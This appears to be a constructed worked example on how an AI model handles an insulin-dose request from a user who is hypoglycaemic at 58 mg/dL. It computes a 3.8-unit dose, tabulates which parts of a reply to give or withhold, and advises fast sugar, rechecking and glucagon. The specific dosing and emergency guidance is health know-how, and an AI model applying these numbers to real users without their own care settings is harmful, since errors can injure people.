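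Suppose a user has the same settings as in the earlier worked example, with a ratio of 10, a correction factor of 45, a target of 110 mg/dL and 1 unit of insulin still active. They write, "I'm at 58 and a bit shaky. Pasta's nearly ready, 60 g of carbs. How much should I take?" The formula gives a perfectly ordinary dose:

*60 ÷ 10 + (58 − 110) ÷ 45 − 1 ≈ 6 − 1.2 − 1 = 3.8 units*

The user's glucose is 58, which is already hypoglycaemia, and their earlier insulin is still lowering it. The new dose is correctly calculated to bring them to 110 once they have digested the meal. But if they inject now, it could start working before the pasta raises their glucose, and they could lose consciousness.

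| Part of the reply | Give or withhold? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't inject yet. Your glucose is low." | Give first | The user may be holding the syringe |
| "Have 15 grams of fast sugar now, such as glucose tablets or half a cup of fruit juice." | Give at once | It starts to raise glucose within minutes |
| "Check again in 15 minutes, and repeat if you're still below 70." | Give at once | One treatment may not be enough |
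| "Tell someone near you. If you become confused or pass out, they should call an ambulance and use glucagon if you have it." | Give at once | The user may soon be unable to read or type |
| "Take 3.8 units." | Withhold for now | It is unsafe at this reading, which will soon be out of date |
| "Skip your insulin tonight." | Withhold | Too little insulin can lead to ketoacidosis |

If a relative is typing because the user can't swallow safely or has passed out, the assistant should instead tell the relative to call an ambulance first, then give glucagon if they have it, and to put no food or drink in the user's mouth.

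A bare refusal would have withheld the advice about sugar as well as the dose. "Ask your diabetes team" would have been little better, since the user could have spent the next ten minutes on hold while their glucose kept falling. The right reply tells the user exactly what to do and withholds only the dose they asked for.

The user will still need insulin for the pasta. Once they have recovered and the food is in front of them, the assistant can ask for a new reading and ask what their care plan says about dosing after a low. If the reading is 95 and the earlier unit is still active, the formula gives about 4.7 units. The assistant could work that out from the clinic's settings or send the user to a calculator. If the user had no settings, the assistant would give the same advice about the low and then direct them to the clinic's out-of-hours line for the dose.
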